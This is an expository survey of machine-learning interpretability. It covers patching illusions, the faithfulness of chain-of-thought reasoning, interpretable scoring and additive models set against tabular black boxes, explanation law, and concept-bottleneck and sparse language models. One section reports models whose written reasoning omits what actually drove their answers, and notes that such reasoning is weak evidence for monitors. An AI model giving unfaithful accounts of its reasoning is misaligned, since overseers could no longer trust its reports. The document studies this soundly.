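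Makelov and colleagues argued in 2023 that interventions can also produce illusions. Suppose neuron A is 1 for landmarks in Rome and −1 for landmarks in Paris, but nothing later in the network uses it. Neuron B is always 0, but raising it to 1 would make the model answer "Rome". A researcher who patches along the direction "A plus B" from a Rome prompt into a Paris prompt changes the activations from (−1, 0) to (0, 1). The model now answers "Rome", and the researcher may conclude that she has found where it stores the city. But the patch worked only by raising B, which is 0 for every landmark, while the neuron that does store the city has no effect on the answer. Patching A and B separately would reveal this, since neither patch would change the answer.

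Successful patches therefore need controls, and the best evidence comes from several tests that are unlikely to go wrong in the same way. Every explanation of how a model works, whether or not it was made after training, depends on interventions that someone chose, and an intervention that no one has tried may still prove it wrong.

### Asking the model to explain itself

Many language models write out their reasoning, or chain of thought, before answering. This kind of explanation is unusual because the model produces it and can also use it to compute the answer. When a model writes "17 × 3 = 51" and then adds 9, it can use the written 51 instead of calculating it again. If someone changes the 51 to 61 and the answer changes from 60 to 70, the model was relying on that line.

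But activations inside the model can also affect the answer without appearing in the written reasoning. Madsen and colleagues stress that ordinary training does not force this reasoning to match the computation that produces the answer. They cite studies from 2023 to 2025 on models whose reasoning sounds right but does not reflect how they reached the answer. A clear example is Claude 3.5 Haiku, whose explanation of how it added 36 and 59 did not match its attribution graph, although it gave that explanation after answering.

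A particular piece of reasoning can be faithful even if nothing guarantees that it is. To test whether the reasoning leaves out something that influenced the answer, a researcher can ask the same questions with and without a hint, such as a remark that a professor favours option C. Suppose the hint changes the answer to C on 40 questions, and the reasoning mentions the professor on 12 of them, or 30% of the cases where the hint apparently made a difference. The researcher should repeat each question several times, because a model's answers can also change by chance.

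This test measures whether a model reports one planted influence, and a model that mentions professors may still leave out something else. The researcher must also know in advance what to plant. Reading the reasoning can therefore reveal a bad motive when the model writes it down, but reasoning that shows no bad motive is much weaker evidence that there was none.

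## Interpretable models for high-stakes decisions

Rudin's answer to unreliable explanations was to use models that don't need them. She suggested that, for certain high-stakes decisions, no organisation should deploy a black box if an interpretable model performs equally well. Selling a black box in that situation could count as false advertising. A weaker rule she suggested would require anyone who introduces a black box to report how accurate interpretable methods are on the same task. Courts and hospitals could then judge whether any extra accuracy was worth the opacity.

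Neither rule bans black boxes outright, and Rudin admitted that applying the strong rule too broadly could deter companies from useful work. Rudin and colleagues added that interpretability is probably unnecessary when little is at stake, as in advertising, or when a person can check the result, as when software outlines the heart's chambers.

The strong rule is hard to enforce because failed attempts to build a good interpretable model do not prove that none exists. The weaker rule requires only an honest attempt. Both rules need a definition of "equally well". If a court tests a model on 1,000 defendants and it is right about 65% of the time, chance alone could move that figure by three percentage points in either direction, so a regulator would have to decide how large a difference to ignore.

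### The supposed price of interpretability

The strong rule would achieve nothing if interpretable models were always less accurate. DARPA's chart of accuracy against explainability suggested that they were, and Rudin used it as her main example of a belief that people held without evidence. She objected that the chart had no data behind it and left unspecified which algorithms it compared. Comparing a decision-tree program from 1984 with a deep network from 2018, for example, would be unfair. Anyone can also create an artificial trade-off by removing parts of a complex model until it performs worse.

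A trade-off between accuracy and interpretability is unavoidable in one narrow sense. The best short rule list can never make fewer errors on the training data than the best model of any kind. But it may make fewer errors on new cases, which is what matters, because it cannot memorise accidents in the training data. Rudin and colleagues accept that very small models usually lose some accuracy, but deny that interpretable models in general do. They define interpretability broadly enough to include many larger models, which makes their claim more plausible but also harder to refute.

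Another argument for interpretable models is that reading them helps people find mistakes in the data. Rudin worked on predicting failures in New York City's electrical grid, using records that went back to the 1890s. On a fixed version of the data, the algorithms' performance differed by at most 1%. The larger gains in accuracy came from reading the models, noticing mistakes in the data and starting again.

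This is a good reason to use interpretable models while cleaning up data, but it does not show that the final model must be interpretable. Post-hoc explanations can reveal some of the same mistakes. Rudin mentions a network that used the word "portable" on chest X-rays, which indicated the type of machine, not the state of the patient's lungs. She thought an interpretable model, "or even an explainable model", would have exposed the problem.

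### Three rules instead of 130 questions

An algorithm called CORELS produces rule lists, which are chains of if-then statements. It looks for the list f that minimises

(share of training cases that f gets wrong) + λ × (number of rules in f)

This is the general formula for interpretable models, with a penalty of λ for each rule. If λ is 0.01 and there are 1,000 training cases, a rule is worth adding only if it corrects more than 10 errors.

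CORELS can't try every possible list, so it uses mathematical shortcuts to discard large groups of them. Suppose the first three rules of a list misclassify 20% of all the cases. Whatever rules follow, the list's total can't be lower than 0.23, which is 0.20 for the errors plus 0.03 for the three rules. If CORELS has found a list that scores 0.22, it can skip every list that starts with those three rules. When the search ends, CORELS has proved that no list made from the same conditions scores better on the training data. Older tree-learning programs add conditions one at a time without this guarantee, and Rudin says they may use 200 conditions where five would be enough.

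For defendants in Broward County, Florida, CORELS found this list in under a minute:

1. If the person is male and aged 18 to 20, predict an arrest within two years.
2. Otherwise, if the person is aged 21 to 23 and has two or three prior offences, predict an arrest.
3. Otherwise, if the person has more than three prior offences, predict an arrest.
4. Otherwise, predict no arrest.

Rudin reports that this list and COMPAS had similar rates of both kinds of error on the Florida data, although COMPAS can use more than 130 inputs. In a similar comparison in 2018, Julia Dressel and Hany Farid found that COMPAS was right about 65% of the time, and a simple formula that used only age and number of prior convictions about 67%. A more flexible model with seven inputs did no better, which suggests that these records contain little else that helps predict an arrest.

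Fewer inputs also mean fewer mistakes in filling in the form. If each answer has a 1% chance of containing a typing error, about 73% of forms with 130 answers will contain at least one error, compared with 3% of forms with three answers. Rudin cites the case of Glenn Rodriguez, who was denied parole because of a miscalculated COMPAS score.

The rule list is also easier to criticise. Anyone can see that it predicts an arrest for a 19-year-old man with no prior offences but not for a woman of the same age with the same record. A court that found this unacceptable could ask for a list that ignores sex and find out how much less accurate it is.

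However, COMPAS is weak evidence about deep networks. As Rudin notes, experts designed it by hand, and it is probably a black box only because it is secret. The comparison shows that courts could replace a secret model with a public one. The result for the more flexible model is more relevant, but it covers only one prediction problem, on which every method makes many mistakes.

### Scores that people can add up

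Doctors and parole boards have long used scoring systems, which add up a few points for each risk factor a person has. Rudin traces these systems to a 1928 model by the sociologist Ernest Burgess, designed to predict whether prisoners would break parole. It gave points for being a "ne'er do well" or a recent immigrant, so an interpretable model can still be unjust.

Doctors usually design such scores by hand, and one of Rudin's collaborators spent months trying. Her group's RiskSLIM algorithm does the same job by minimising

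(1/n) Σ log(1 + exp(−yᵢ Σ bⱼxᵢⱼ)) + λ × (number of bⱼ that are not zero)

Here xᵢⱼ is the value of factor j for person i, and yᵢ is 1 if that person was arrested again and −1 if not. Each bⱼ is the number of points for factor j and must be a whole number from −10 to 10. The first term is the standard loss for logistic regression, and the second keeps the list of factors short.

A hypothetical risk score starts at −1, adds 1 for two or more prior arrests, adds 1 for being under 25 and subtracts 1 for being over 40. A total of s corresponds to a risk of 1 ÷ (1 + e⁻ˢ). A 22-year-old with three prior arrests scores 1, a risk of 73%. A 45-year-old with none scores −2, a risk of 12%.

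Finding the best points is difficult because they must be whole numbers. With 20 factors and 21 possible values for each, there are about 10²⁶ combinations. Fitting an ordinary logistic regression and rounding its coefficients is much faster but often inaccurate. If three factors each deserve 0.4 points, for example, rounding removes all three, although together they are worth 1.2 points. RiskSLIM can find an optimal or nearly optimal score within a few minutes when the number of factors is moderate.

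### Asthma and pneumonia

Many relationships are too irregular for a few points. Risk might fall steeply with age until 25, stay level until 60 and then rise. A generalised additive model learns a separate curve for each variable and adds up the results:

F(x) = β₀ + f₁(x₁) + f₂(x₂) + … + fₙ(xₙ)

Here β₀ is a constant and fⱼ is the curve for variable j. A person can plot each curve and see exactly how that variable affects every prediction. The explainable boosting machine (EBM), a popular version, builds each curve from many tiny decision trees. It can also include terms for pairs of variables, which a person can read as a coloured grid.

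The best-known example is from 2015, when Rich Caruana and colleagues used a model of this kind to predict which patients with pneumonia would die. In an earlier project, from the 1990s, the most accurate model had been a neural network. Another program, which learned rules from the same records, had produced a rule that asthma lowers the risk of dying. Pneumonia patients with asthma did die less often in those records, because hospitals treated them more intensively. If a hospital had sent these patients home as low-risk, some of them could have died. The researchers decided not to use the neural network, mainly because it might have learned other dangerous patterns that nobody knew about.

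The additive model learned the same pattern about asthma, but doctors could see the term responsible and remove or correct it. The model was also no less accurate than the alternatives. Given one patient who died and one who survived, it ranked the patient who died as higher-risk about 86% of the time, compared with 85% for a random forest and 84% for logistic regression. This measure is called the area under the ROC curve (AUC), and guessing would score 50%.

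Testing the network on more hospital records would not have exposed the problem, because the pattern was present in the records. The pattern would have done harm only once the hospital used the predictions to change how it treated people. Removing the asthma term may not remove the whole effect. If patients with asthma tend to take certain drugs, the curves for those drugs may still contain part of it, and someone has to know enough medicine to look for it.

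Additive models have done well in lending too. In 2018 the credit-scoring company FICO held a competition in which entrants had to build a black-box model to predict who would default on a loan, and then explain the model. According to Rudin, interpretable models did just as well as black-box models on the data, and her team won a prize with an additive model.

### Tests on tables of data

Most of Rudin's examples involve tables with meaningful columns, such as age or number of past offences. In 2021, she and her colleagues wrote that most methods perform similarly on such data and that neural networks generally have no advantage. Larger and more recent tests are less favourable to this claim.

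Erickson, Purucker and colleagues (2025), in *TabArena*, chose 51 data sets from 1,053 candidates and compared 16 kinds of model on them. They rated the models with Elo scores, as chess players are rated, by counting how often one model beat another. A random forest with default settings has a rating of 1000, and a lead of 400 points means that a model should win 91% of the time. These are the results for tuned versions of four models:

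| Model | Type | Elo rating | How much lower the best method's error was, on average |
|---|---|---|---|
| EBM | Additive, interpretable | 1236 | 15.0% |
| XGBoost | Boosted trees | 1409 | 9.4% |
| TabM | Neural network | 1455 | 7.7% |
| CatBoost | Boosted trees | 1475 | 7.8% |

Boosted trees are long sequences of decision trees, each of which corrects the errors of the ones before it, so they are about as hard to read as a random forest. CatBoost's lead of 239 points over the EBM means it should be more accurate on roughly 80% of data sets.

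But Elo ratings are based on wins, regardless of their margin. If the best method on some task had an AUC of 0.90, meaning it ranked 10% of pairs wrongly, the averages in the last column suggest that the EBM would have an AUC of about 0.88 and CatBoost about 0.89. A hospital might reasonably give up one percentage point for a model that its doctors can check, though that point could matter a lot over a million patients.

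The EBM had a slight advantage because the researchers did not enforce the one-hour training limit on it. But they compared the models on fixed data sets without improving the columns, which left out the stage where Rudin thinks interpretability helps most.

The strongest competitors are now tabular foundation models. These are transformers trained on huge numbers of tables, many of them artificial. Given the labelled rows of a new table along with the unlabelled ones, they can predict the missing labels without further training. *TabAbax* (Cheng, Gao and colleagues, 2026) reported that one of these models, TabPFN-3, had a TabArena rating of 1626 in October 2026, and that the paper's own model ranked only eleventh with 1676. *TabPFN-3.5* (2026) reported even better results for TabPFN-3's successor. The 2026 ratings come from a different set of competitors, so they are not strictly comparable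 with the earlier ones, but additive models are unlikely to have caught up.

The advantage of these models varies by use. In *Tabular Foundation Models Are Effectively Shallow* (2026), XGBoost scored higher than TabPFN-3 on two collections of intensive-care records (0.819 to 0.792 and 0.792 to 0.759), but lower on smaller data sets about diabetes and heart disease.

Lending is closer to the decisions Rudin had in mind. In *Tabular Foundation Models for Credit Risk Prediction*, Baesens, Goethals and colleagues (2026) compared 33 methods on 14 loan data sets. TabPFN-3 had an average AUC of 0.764 at predicting defaults, and CatBoost had 0.750. When the researchers cut the larger data sets down to 750 loans, TabPFN-3 scored 0.700, CatBoost 0.677 and logistic regression 0.673. CatBoost, the black box that banks most often use as a benchmark, was therefore hardly better than logistic regression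 when data were scarce, but TabPFN-3, a newer black box, was clearly better than both.

Logistic regression was the best of the leading methods at estimating the overall default rate, with an average error of 0.08 percentage points. TabPFN-3 underestimated the rate on all 14 data sets, by an average of 1.42 points. A bank can correct this with a separate adjustment, but one that didn't notice might set aside too little money. The study did not include additive models, so it doesn't show whether they would have closed the gap in AUC.

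Smaller studies also tend to find that interpretable models are modestly less accurate. *Investigating the Duality of Interpretability and Explainability in Machine Learning* (2025) reports that Johansson and colleagues found opaque combinations of models more accurate on 16 drug-research tasks, but that the loss of accuracy from using a readable model was limited. It also describes a study of public policy decisions that found no direct trade-off between accuracy and interpretability, but also found that the supposedly interpretable models were not inherently easier to explain.

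Choosing the right interpretable model takes work too. *Interpretable ML Under the Microscope* compared 16 interpretable methods on 216 data sets. For predicting quantities, EBMs and symbolic regression, which searches for a short formula, usually performed best. For yes-or-no questions, which include most decisions about parole and loans, no method was consistently best, and the properties of a data set did not reliably indicate which method would be. An organisation that tried only one interpretable method before reporting failure would therefore not have made a serious attempt, so a regulator who adopted Rudin's weaker rule should require several.

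The claim that interpretable models lose no accuracy on tabular data is false as a generalisation about today's methods. It holds for some problems, including predicting arrests from the Florida records, but on many others interpretable models seem to be slightly less accurate than black boxes, and the newest black boxes have widened the gap.

### Bird parts as reasons

A photograph has no meaningful columns, so images need a different kind of interpretable model. Chaofan Chen, Rudin and colleagues proposed one in 2019, based on the way bird experts point to a head or a wing to justify an identification. Their prototype network learns a set of small patches from training images, such as the head of a clay-coloured sparrow. It compares each patch with every part of a new image, and then adds up the evidence for each class:

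score for a class = Σ wⱼ × sⱼ

Here sⱼ is the similarity between prototype j and the part of the image that matches it best, and wⱼ is the weight of that prototype. If a head prototype has a similarity of 4 and a weight of 1, and a throat prototype has a similarity of 3 and a weight of 0.5, together they add 5.5 to the score for sparrows. The user can see the prototypes, the matching parts of the image and the numbers. The network computes its answer from these similarities, so they are not an explanation added afterwards.

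Rudin described the prototype networks as "approximately as accurate" as the ordinary networks they were based on. That is fair, although on a standard set of 200 bird species, some were up to 3.5 percentage points less accurate and others were more accurate.

A bigger problem is that image patches the network scores as similar may not look alike to people. The network compares lists of activations from its last convolutional layer, which an ordinary deep network also produces. Adrian Hoffmann and colleagues showed in 2021 that adding noise too faint to see could make a prototype of a bird's head match a bird's belly. Compressing the images, which people hardly notice, could also change the similarities a great deal.

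The network may have matched two bird heads because of image compression, even though a user who sees them side by side will assume it matched their shape or colour. The final addition is transparent, but most of the computation happens before it and is as hard to follow as in any other image network. To find out why the network treats two patches as similar, researchers would need the same methods they use on ordinary black boxes.

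### Whether readable models help their users

Rudin expected transparency to help people combine a model's output with their own knowledge. For example, a judge who can see how a risk score is calculated will notice if it leaves out the seriousness of the current crime. COMPAS scores leave it out, but perhaps not all judges know this.

Forough Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues tested part of this idea in experiments published in 2021, with about 3,800 participants in total. People estimated the prices of New York apartments using a model based on either two or eight facts about each apartment. Some saw the model's formula, and others saw only its predictions. Participants who saw the two-fact formula were better at guessing what the model would predict. But seeing the formula did not make people better at deciding when to follow the model, and it made them worse at noticing when the model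 was badly wrong about an unusual apartment. The researchers suspected that the extra information distracted participants.

These experiments are good evidence that people can see a model's formula and still miss its mistakes. They are weaker evidence about the pneumonia model, because specialists examined its curves at length before anyone used them on patients, whereas the participants were not property experts and had little at stake. Still, a busy judge with a risk score may be more like these participants than like Caruana's doctors. Rudin and colleagues claim only that an interpretable model lets people decide whether to trust it, and the experiments suggest that people may decide badly.

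Some philosophers think the demand for interpretability is a mistake. Alex John London argued in 2019 that medicine has always relied on treatments that work for unknown reasons. Doctors prescribed aspirin for decades before anyone knew how it relieves pain, and they still don't fully understand how lithium works. They trust these drugs because of careful trials, and London thinks they should judge software the same way. In 2020, Maya Krishnan argued that people want interpretability only as a means to ends such as avoiding discrimination or justifying a decision, and that there are often more direct ways to achieve them. To find out whether a lender treats women unfairly, for instance, one can compare its decisions about men and women with similar finances.

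In the asthma example, the dangerous model would have passed a test on old records, but a trial in which hospitals followed its advice might have revealed the harm. Such trials are slow and expensive, though, and some patients might have died before the trial ended. Reading the model revealed the danger without putting anyone at risk. Parole decisions are also hard to test in a trial, because nobody learns what prisoners who were denied parole would have done if released. London's argument is strong where good trials are possible, but elsewhere an interpretable model can help people find mistakes that testing would miss.

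Krishnan is right that comparing outcomes is often the best test for a known problem such as discrimination. But it works only for problems someone has thought of. Nobody would have compared patients with and without asthma unless they already suspected a problem.

### What the law requires

No major law has adopted Rudin's strong rule. Article 22 of the European Union's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) gives people the right, with some exceptions, not to be subject to solely automated decisions that have legal or similarly significant effects. Rudin complained that the rules left unclear whether an explanation had to be accurate or complete.

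The EU's Court of Justice has since clarified the duties. In 2023, it ruled that a credit score can itself count as an automated decision if a lender relies on it heavily. In 2025, in a case about a woman who was refused a mobile phone contract, it ruled that a company must give an understandable explanation of the procedure and principles it actually applied, and that handing over a complicated formula is not enough. The 2025 ruling fits Rudin's distinction between secrecy and complexity.

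In the United States, a lender that refuses credit must tell the applicant the specific main reasons, and saying that the score was too low is not enough. If the lender uses an additive model, it can find the reasons by checking which terms lowered the score most. A black-box model requires a post-hoc method such as SHAP, and another equally well-regarded method may give different reasons.

Article 86 of the EU's AI Act covers many high-risk uses of AI. It lets people seriously affected by a decision ask for a clear explanation of the AI system's role and the main elements of the decision. The EU has postponed most of the Act's duties for high-risk systems to December 2027.

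A lender can satisfy these laws with a black box and a good enough explanation. A popular type of explanation gives a small change that would have reversed the decision, such as having $1,000 less debt. Rudin pointed out that the smallest change differs from person to person. Someone with a secure job may find it easy to pay off $1,000, while someone else may find it easier to get a better job. The explanation also doesn't show whether the lender was right to consider debt.

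### What mechanistic research changes

Rudin's claim about tabular data is mostly about accuracy, so research on how networks work internally cannot settle it. Understanding a network does not change whether a scoring system is as accurate.

Researchers have begun to study the mechanisms of tabular foundation models, which could still make the choice less stark. *TabPFN Through The Looking Glass* (2026) reports interpretable structure inside TabPFN, though it describes general understanding of such models as "very limited". According to Cheng and colleagues, *A Mechanistic Study of Tabular Foundation Models* (2026) found that quite different models make predictions in a simple way, based on how similar a new row is to the labelled ones, and that many of their layers contribute little.

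If that is right, a bank could in principle tell a rejected applicant which past borrowers counted most in the decision. *Interpretable Tabular Foundation Models via In-Context Kernel Regression* (2026) describes an attempt to build models that openly work this way. This would be a real improvement, but it might have the same weakness as the prototype networks, because the applicant could see which borrowers the model treated as similar but would still need to know why.

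A different approach uses the opaque network only to produce a readable model. GAMformer, which *Interpretable Tabular Foundation Models via In-Context Kernel Regression* attributes to Mueller and colleagues, takes a table as input and outputs the curves of an additive model. People can check the curves without understanding how the network found them, just as they can read the three rules CORELS produces without following its search.

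Rudin's position is harder to defend for language tasks. No rule list or scoring system can translate a contract or answer a patient's questions nearly as well as a large language model. The features and circuits that researchers have found inside these models don't provide a simpler replacement either, because they cover only a small part of what the models do. Guide Labs and others are trying to train language models that are interpretable from the start.

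Many high-stakes uses of language models still end in a simple decision, and Rudin's weaker rule makes sense for those. A hospital could have a language model read a patient's notes and fill in a table with entries such as "has asthma" and "smokes". A nurse could check each entry against the notes, and an additive model could then estimate the risk. The language model would still be a black box, but people could verify everything it contributed. The hospital could also measure how much accuracy it lost compared with letting the language model estimate the risk directly.

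## Training language models to be interpretable

When a nurse can check the table that a language model fills in, the hospital has a readable step between the network and the decision. Concept bottleneck models put such a step inside a single network. Pang Wei Koh and colleagues introduced the name in *Concept Bottleneck Models* (2020). The first part of the network, g, turns an input x into values for concepts that people have chosen, and the second part, f, predicts the answer from those values alone:

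x → g(x) → f(g(x))

Given a knee X-ray, g might estimate whether there are bone spurs, and f would use this and similar estimates to grade the arthritis. If g gets a concept wrong, a doctor can correct the estimate and see how the grade changes. In tests by Koh and colleagues, these models made about as many errors as ordinary networks. The idea goes back to at least 2009, according to *CHOQOLATE* (2026), but early versions needed people to label the concepts in every training example.

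The main weakness is leakage, in which a concept's value carries information not covered by its name. Suppose g outputs 0.90 for younger patients with bone spurs and 0.92 for older ones. The second part, f, can then use the patient's age, although the doctor sees only "bone spurs". Training f on the true labels, which are 0 or 1, prevents it from learning to do this. Koh and colleagues preferred to train both parts together, which allows leakage. *Do Concept Bottleneck Models Learn as Intended?* (Margeloiu, 2021) found that the learned concepts did not correspond to anything meaningful in the input. The evidence came from post-hoc explanation methods, which have faults of their own, but the worry about joint training doesn't depend on them.

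### A library of 33,732 concepts

A language model needs a much larger vocabulary of concepts than an arthritis classifier. Madsen and colleagues built one to train Steerling-8B, a model with about 8 billion weights that Guide Labs described in August 2026. They cut 6.6 million documents into 44 million short passages and had an existing language model tag each passage with its topics, purpose and tone, which produced about 14 million different tags. A clustering program sorted the tags into 80,000 groups, putting "missing pet" and "missing dog" together, for example. The researchers discarded about 17,000 incoherent groups, had a language model name the others, and merged near-duplicates, leaving 33,732 concepts. A smaller model then used this list to label more than a trillion tokens of training text.

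A language model can invent a plausible name for a meaningless group, so the researchers had people check both the groups and their names. Nine annotators saw only the words that were unusually common in a concept's passages. They judged that the words formed a recognisable concept in 55% of responses and that they did not in 17%, with the rest borderline. Eight annotators then rated possible names for 34 of the concepts without knowing where the names came from. The library's names averaged 3.98 out of 5, names written by people averaged 3.50, and the names of similar but incorrect concepts averaged 2.72.

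The names therefore usually fit the words at least as well as a person's would. But the study covered only 34 concepts, 0.1% of the library, and it tested whether the names describe passages of text, not whether they describe what the trained model computes.

### Splitting a score

Steerling's concept layer comes just before the output. It splits the list of activations at that point, h, into three parts:

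h = Σ kᵢKᵢ + Σ uⱼUⱼ + ε

Here kᵢ, between 0 and 1, measures how active named concept i is, and Kᵢ is the direction the model has learned for it. The second sum does the same for about 101,000 unnamed concepts, which the model learns without labels. The remainder, ε, is what the two sums leave out. In the final version, at most 32 named and 128 unnamed concepts contribute at each token.

The model calculates the score of a possible token y by multiplying h by a list of weights for that token, W_y. This step is linear, so the score splits in the same way:

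score(y) = Σ kᵢ(Kᵢ · W_y) + Σ uⱼ(Uⱼ · W_y) + ε · W_y

Suppose the word "goal" gets 2.1 from a concept for football, 0.9 from one for news reports and −0.4 from one for cooking. If everything without a name adds 1.4, the word's score is 2.1 + 0.9 − 0.4 + 1.4 = 4.0.

The split is exact because the remainder is defined as whatever is left. The scores of almost any language model could be split exactly this way, even with random directions for the concepts, but the remainder would be very large. (The error terms in Anthropic's attribution graphs guarantee an exact match in the same way.) The important question is whether training makes the named concepts, rather than the remainder, account for the scores.

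Guide Labs therefore added three training goals besides predicting text. The model has to identify the concepts in each passage, the unnamed concepts have to account for what the named ones miss, and the two groups should not overlap. Training also randomly drops part of the remainder to keep the model from relying on it too heavily.

To limit leakage, the researchers often replaced the model's own concept values with the correct labels during the first stage of training. They phased this out in the second stage, because no labels are available when people use the model. The labels apply to whole passages, not individual tokens. In a passage about football, the "football" concept has to be active for at least one token, but the labels don't specify which one, so the model could encode other information in its choice of token. Leakage is therefore still possible, even if the concept's name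 fits its direction.

### Five conditions for an explanation

Madsen and colleagues add three conditions to the two they set for faithfulness, agreement and validity. They call a model inherently interpretable with respect to a particular type of explanation if its training ensures all five:

1. Nativeness: the variables in the explanation are part of the computation that produces the output.
2. Agreement: the explanation predicts the effects of changes within a stated error.
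3. Validity: training has prepared the model for those changes.
4. Interpretation: the description of each variable is accurate.
5. Coverage: the variables account for at least a stated share of the prediction, and the explanation reports the rest.

Leakage shows why the fourth condition is separate. If a "sports" concept also carries information about gender, its name is incomplete, even though an explanation may predict exactly what happens when someone changes the concept's value.

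Steerling easily satisfies the first two conditions for changes in the concept layer. Removing the football concept while holding everything else fixed lowers the score for "goal" by exactly 2.1.

To meet the third condition, Guide Labs made Steerling a diffusion language model, which learns by filling in randomly masked tokens. It writes text in blocks of 64 tokens and can fill in the tokens within each block in any order. Because masked words appear throughout training, masking a word in the prompt is a fair way to test how much the word matters. But Guide Labs measures a word's influence with integrated gradients, which move from the mask to the word in small steps. Training doesn't include these intermediate steps, so they do not clearly meet the company's own condition.

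The definition is also narrower than the term "inherently interpretable" suggests. Madsen and colleagues write that they "do not claim that the entire model is human-understandable". Their concept layer contains about 4% of the model's weights. The layers below it compute how active each concept is, and the split doesn't show how. A user can learn that the football concept raised the score for "goal", but not why the model activated that concept.

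The concepts are also mostly topics, which limits what they can explain. A concept for Texas might raise the scores of both "Austin" and "Houston", so it alone would not explain why a model chose the capital. The attribution graph for Claude 3.5 Haiku at least showed a step that combined the state with the request for its capital.

### How much of the prediction has a name

Guide Labs measures coverage by the share of the score's total size that comes from concepts:

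concept contribution = (|named| + |unnamed|) ÷ (|named| + |unnamed| + |remainder|)

The concept contribution averaged 0.876 after the second stage of training and 0.893 after the model had learned to follow instructions. But this measure counts unnamed concepts as well as named ones. In the "goal" example, named concepts add 2.6 to a total of 4.0. If unnamed concepts add 0.9 and the remainder adds 0.5, the concept contribution is 3.5/4.0, or 0.875. It would be the same if named concepts added 0.6 and unnamed ones 2.9, but the named share would then be 15% instead of 65%.

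The share that runs through named concepts is therefore at most about 88%, and could be far lower. Researchers have to work out afterwards what the unnamed concepts mean, as they do with the features of a sparse autoencoder. The unnamed concepts developed along with the model, which is an advantage, but this does not make them easier to name.

The remainder also matters more than its size might suggest. Removing it would have raised the concept contribution to 100%, but when the researchers tried this in a smaller model, they found the loss of capability too large. A share of the score also doesn't exactly measure influence on the decision. If the unnamed concepts added 3 to the score of every token, they would increase the measured contribution without changing any probability, because probabilities depend only on the differences between scores.

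### What the concept layer costs

To test whether the concept layer makes models worse, the researchers trained pairs of models with and without it. Some were ordinary language models that predict the next token, and others were diffusion models. For each type, they trained models of several sizes at each of four computing budgets and estimated the lowest loss achievable at each budget.

For ordinary models, every tenfold increase in computing power reduced the loss by about 13% without the concept layer and 15% with it. For diffusion models, the figures were 11% and 15%. Guide Labs describes the loss penalty from the concept layer as a small, fixed offset, but these figures imply that it shrinks as computing power increases. Part of the reason is that the concept layer made up about 89% of the smallest models, which put them at a disadvantage that diminished with size. The experiment is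 good evidence that the penalty did not grow over the range tested.

The paper claims to cover three orders of magnitude of computing power, but the largest budget for the small models with concepts was only 31 times the smallest. Steerling-8B used about 250 times that largest budget, and there is no matching model without a concept layer to compare it with. Its loss was 2.72, slightly worse than the 2.61 predicted from the small models. The concept layer may not be the cause, because the researchers also found that they had masked too much of the text late in training, which lowered some test scores.

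They compared Steerling with open models of similar size, each of which had used between 2 and 16 times more computing power. These are the average scores, in per cent, on seven tests for the base models and six for the versions trained to follow instructions:

| Model | Base | Instruction-trained |
|---|---|---|
| Steerling-8B | 51.6 | 33.6 |
| LLaMA2 7B | 48.2 | 27.9 |
| DeepSeek 7B | 49.3 | 37.4 |
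| LLaMA3 8B | 60.0 | 55.4 |
| Gemma 1 7B | 60.4 | not listed |
| LLaDA 8B | 61.8 | 54.7 |
| OLMo 2 7B | 67.3 | 51.7 |

Guide Labs says that Steerling comes within about 10% of its peers on average. That is roughly right for the base models, but after instruction training Steerling scores 26% below its peers' average. LLaDA, another diffusion model, did much better than Steerling in both comparisons. Some or all of the gap between the two could come from LLaDA's greater computing power or different training data, so the table can't show how much the concept layer lowers performance. The results do show that a language model with a concept layer can be useful, though all these models are far weaker than the leading commercial ones.

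Earlier attempts were smaller. Madsen and colleagues mention concept bottleneck language models by Sun and colleagues, whose only concepts for one collection of news stories were world, sport, business and technology. They also describe Backpack models, which give each token several readable "sense" vectors, and PRISM, which builds each prediction from prototypes linked to groups of training examples. *Graphical Design of Interpretable Architectures* (2026) calls Steerling the largest publicly available language model that is interpretable by design.

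### Using the concepts to change the output

If the model uses its concepts, changing them should change its output. Guide Labs tested this by adding a concept's direction to the activations in several layers as the model generated text. A language model then scored the text from 0 to 2 on how strongly it expressed the concept and on its quality.

After the first stage of training, about a third of the concepts never became active, however strongly the researchers added their directions. Evidently, these directions did not represent the same concepts in the earlier layers as they did at the output. The researchers then trained the model to respond to added directions, which raised the combined score from 1.02 to 1.15. The earlier version had scored about the same when they only put the concept's name and description in the prompt.

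An independent test was less encouraging. In *Interpretability without actionability*, Basu, Patel and colleagues (2026) gave Steerling descriptions of patients and checked whether it recognised those who needed urgent help. Of 132 dangerous cases written by doctors, it caught 47 and missed 85. For each case, the researchers then set the 20 concepts most closely associated with that type of danger to various values. Surprisingly, the best setting was zero, which corrected 17 of the missed cases but made 25 of the correct ones wrong. Setting random concepts to zero corrected 26 and made 29 wrong, and the difference between using the chosen concepts and random ones was not statistically significant.

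After the random change, the model caught 31% of the cases it had previously missed and 38% of those it had previously caught. Its new answers were therefore almost unrelated to its old ones, as if the change had merely disrupted it. The researchers got better results with Qwen 2.5 7B, an ordinary language model, by adding a direction they had found after training. At the strongest setting, this corrected 19 of 79 missed cases and made only 4 of 65 correct ones wrong.

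This is a serious failure for a model whose concepts are supposed to make errors correctable, but it comes from only one test, on a version released before the August report. Basu and colleagues also describe all of Steerling's concepts as medical, whereas Guide Labs classifies only 8% of them under medicine, so the library may have lacked the right ones. The test also doesn't show that the split of each score is wrong, because a concept can contribute to a score exactly as reported without being useful for correcting a medical judgement.

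### Cutting most of the connections

Leo Gao and colleagues at OpenAI tried to make the computation itself easier to follow, without choosing concepts in advance. In *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits* (2025), they trained transformers in which most weights had to be zero. Each neuron then connects to only a few others, so there are fewer connections to explain, and training is less able to spread one computation over many neurons.

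The researchers tested the models on simple tasks, mostly in Python code. In one task, the model has to close a piece of quoted text with the same type of quotation mark that opened it. In the circuit they found, one neuron detects quotation marks of either type, and another is positive for double marks and negative for single ones. An attention head uses the first neuron to find the opening mark and copies the second neuron's value to the end of the text. The model then outputs the matching mark.

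The researchers found such circuits by removing as many parts as they could without spoiling performance on the task. On average, the circuits in sparse models were about 16 times smaller than those in ordinary models with a similar loss. The circuits could do the tasks on their own, and removing only them severely damaged the network's performance.

*Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable* (2026) found that a substantial fraction of the nonzero weights in these transformers could be explained one at a time, which was not true of ordinary models. This addresses the problem that polysemantic neurons make circuits hard to read.

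Gao and colleagues estimated that their sparse models needed 100 to 1,000 times more computing power than ordinary models of equal ability, a much larger increase than Steerling's. They also had difficulty keeping the circuits readable beyond tens of millions of non-zero weights, and the tasks were far simpler than most of what people ask language models to do. Researchers can explain a computation more fully with sparse models than with Steerling, but so far only in small models.

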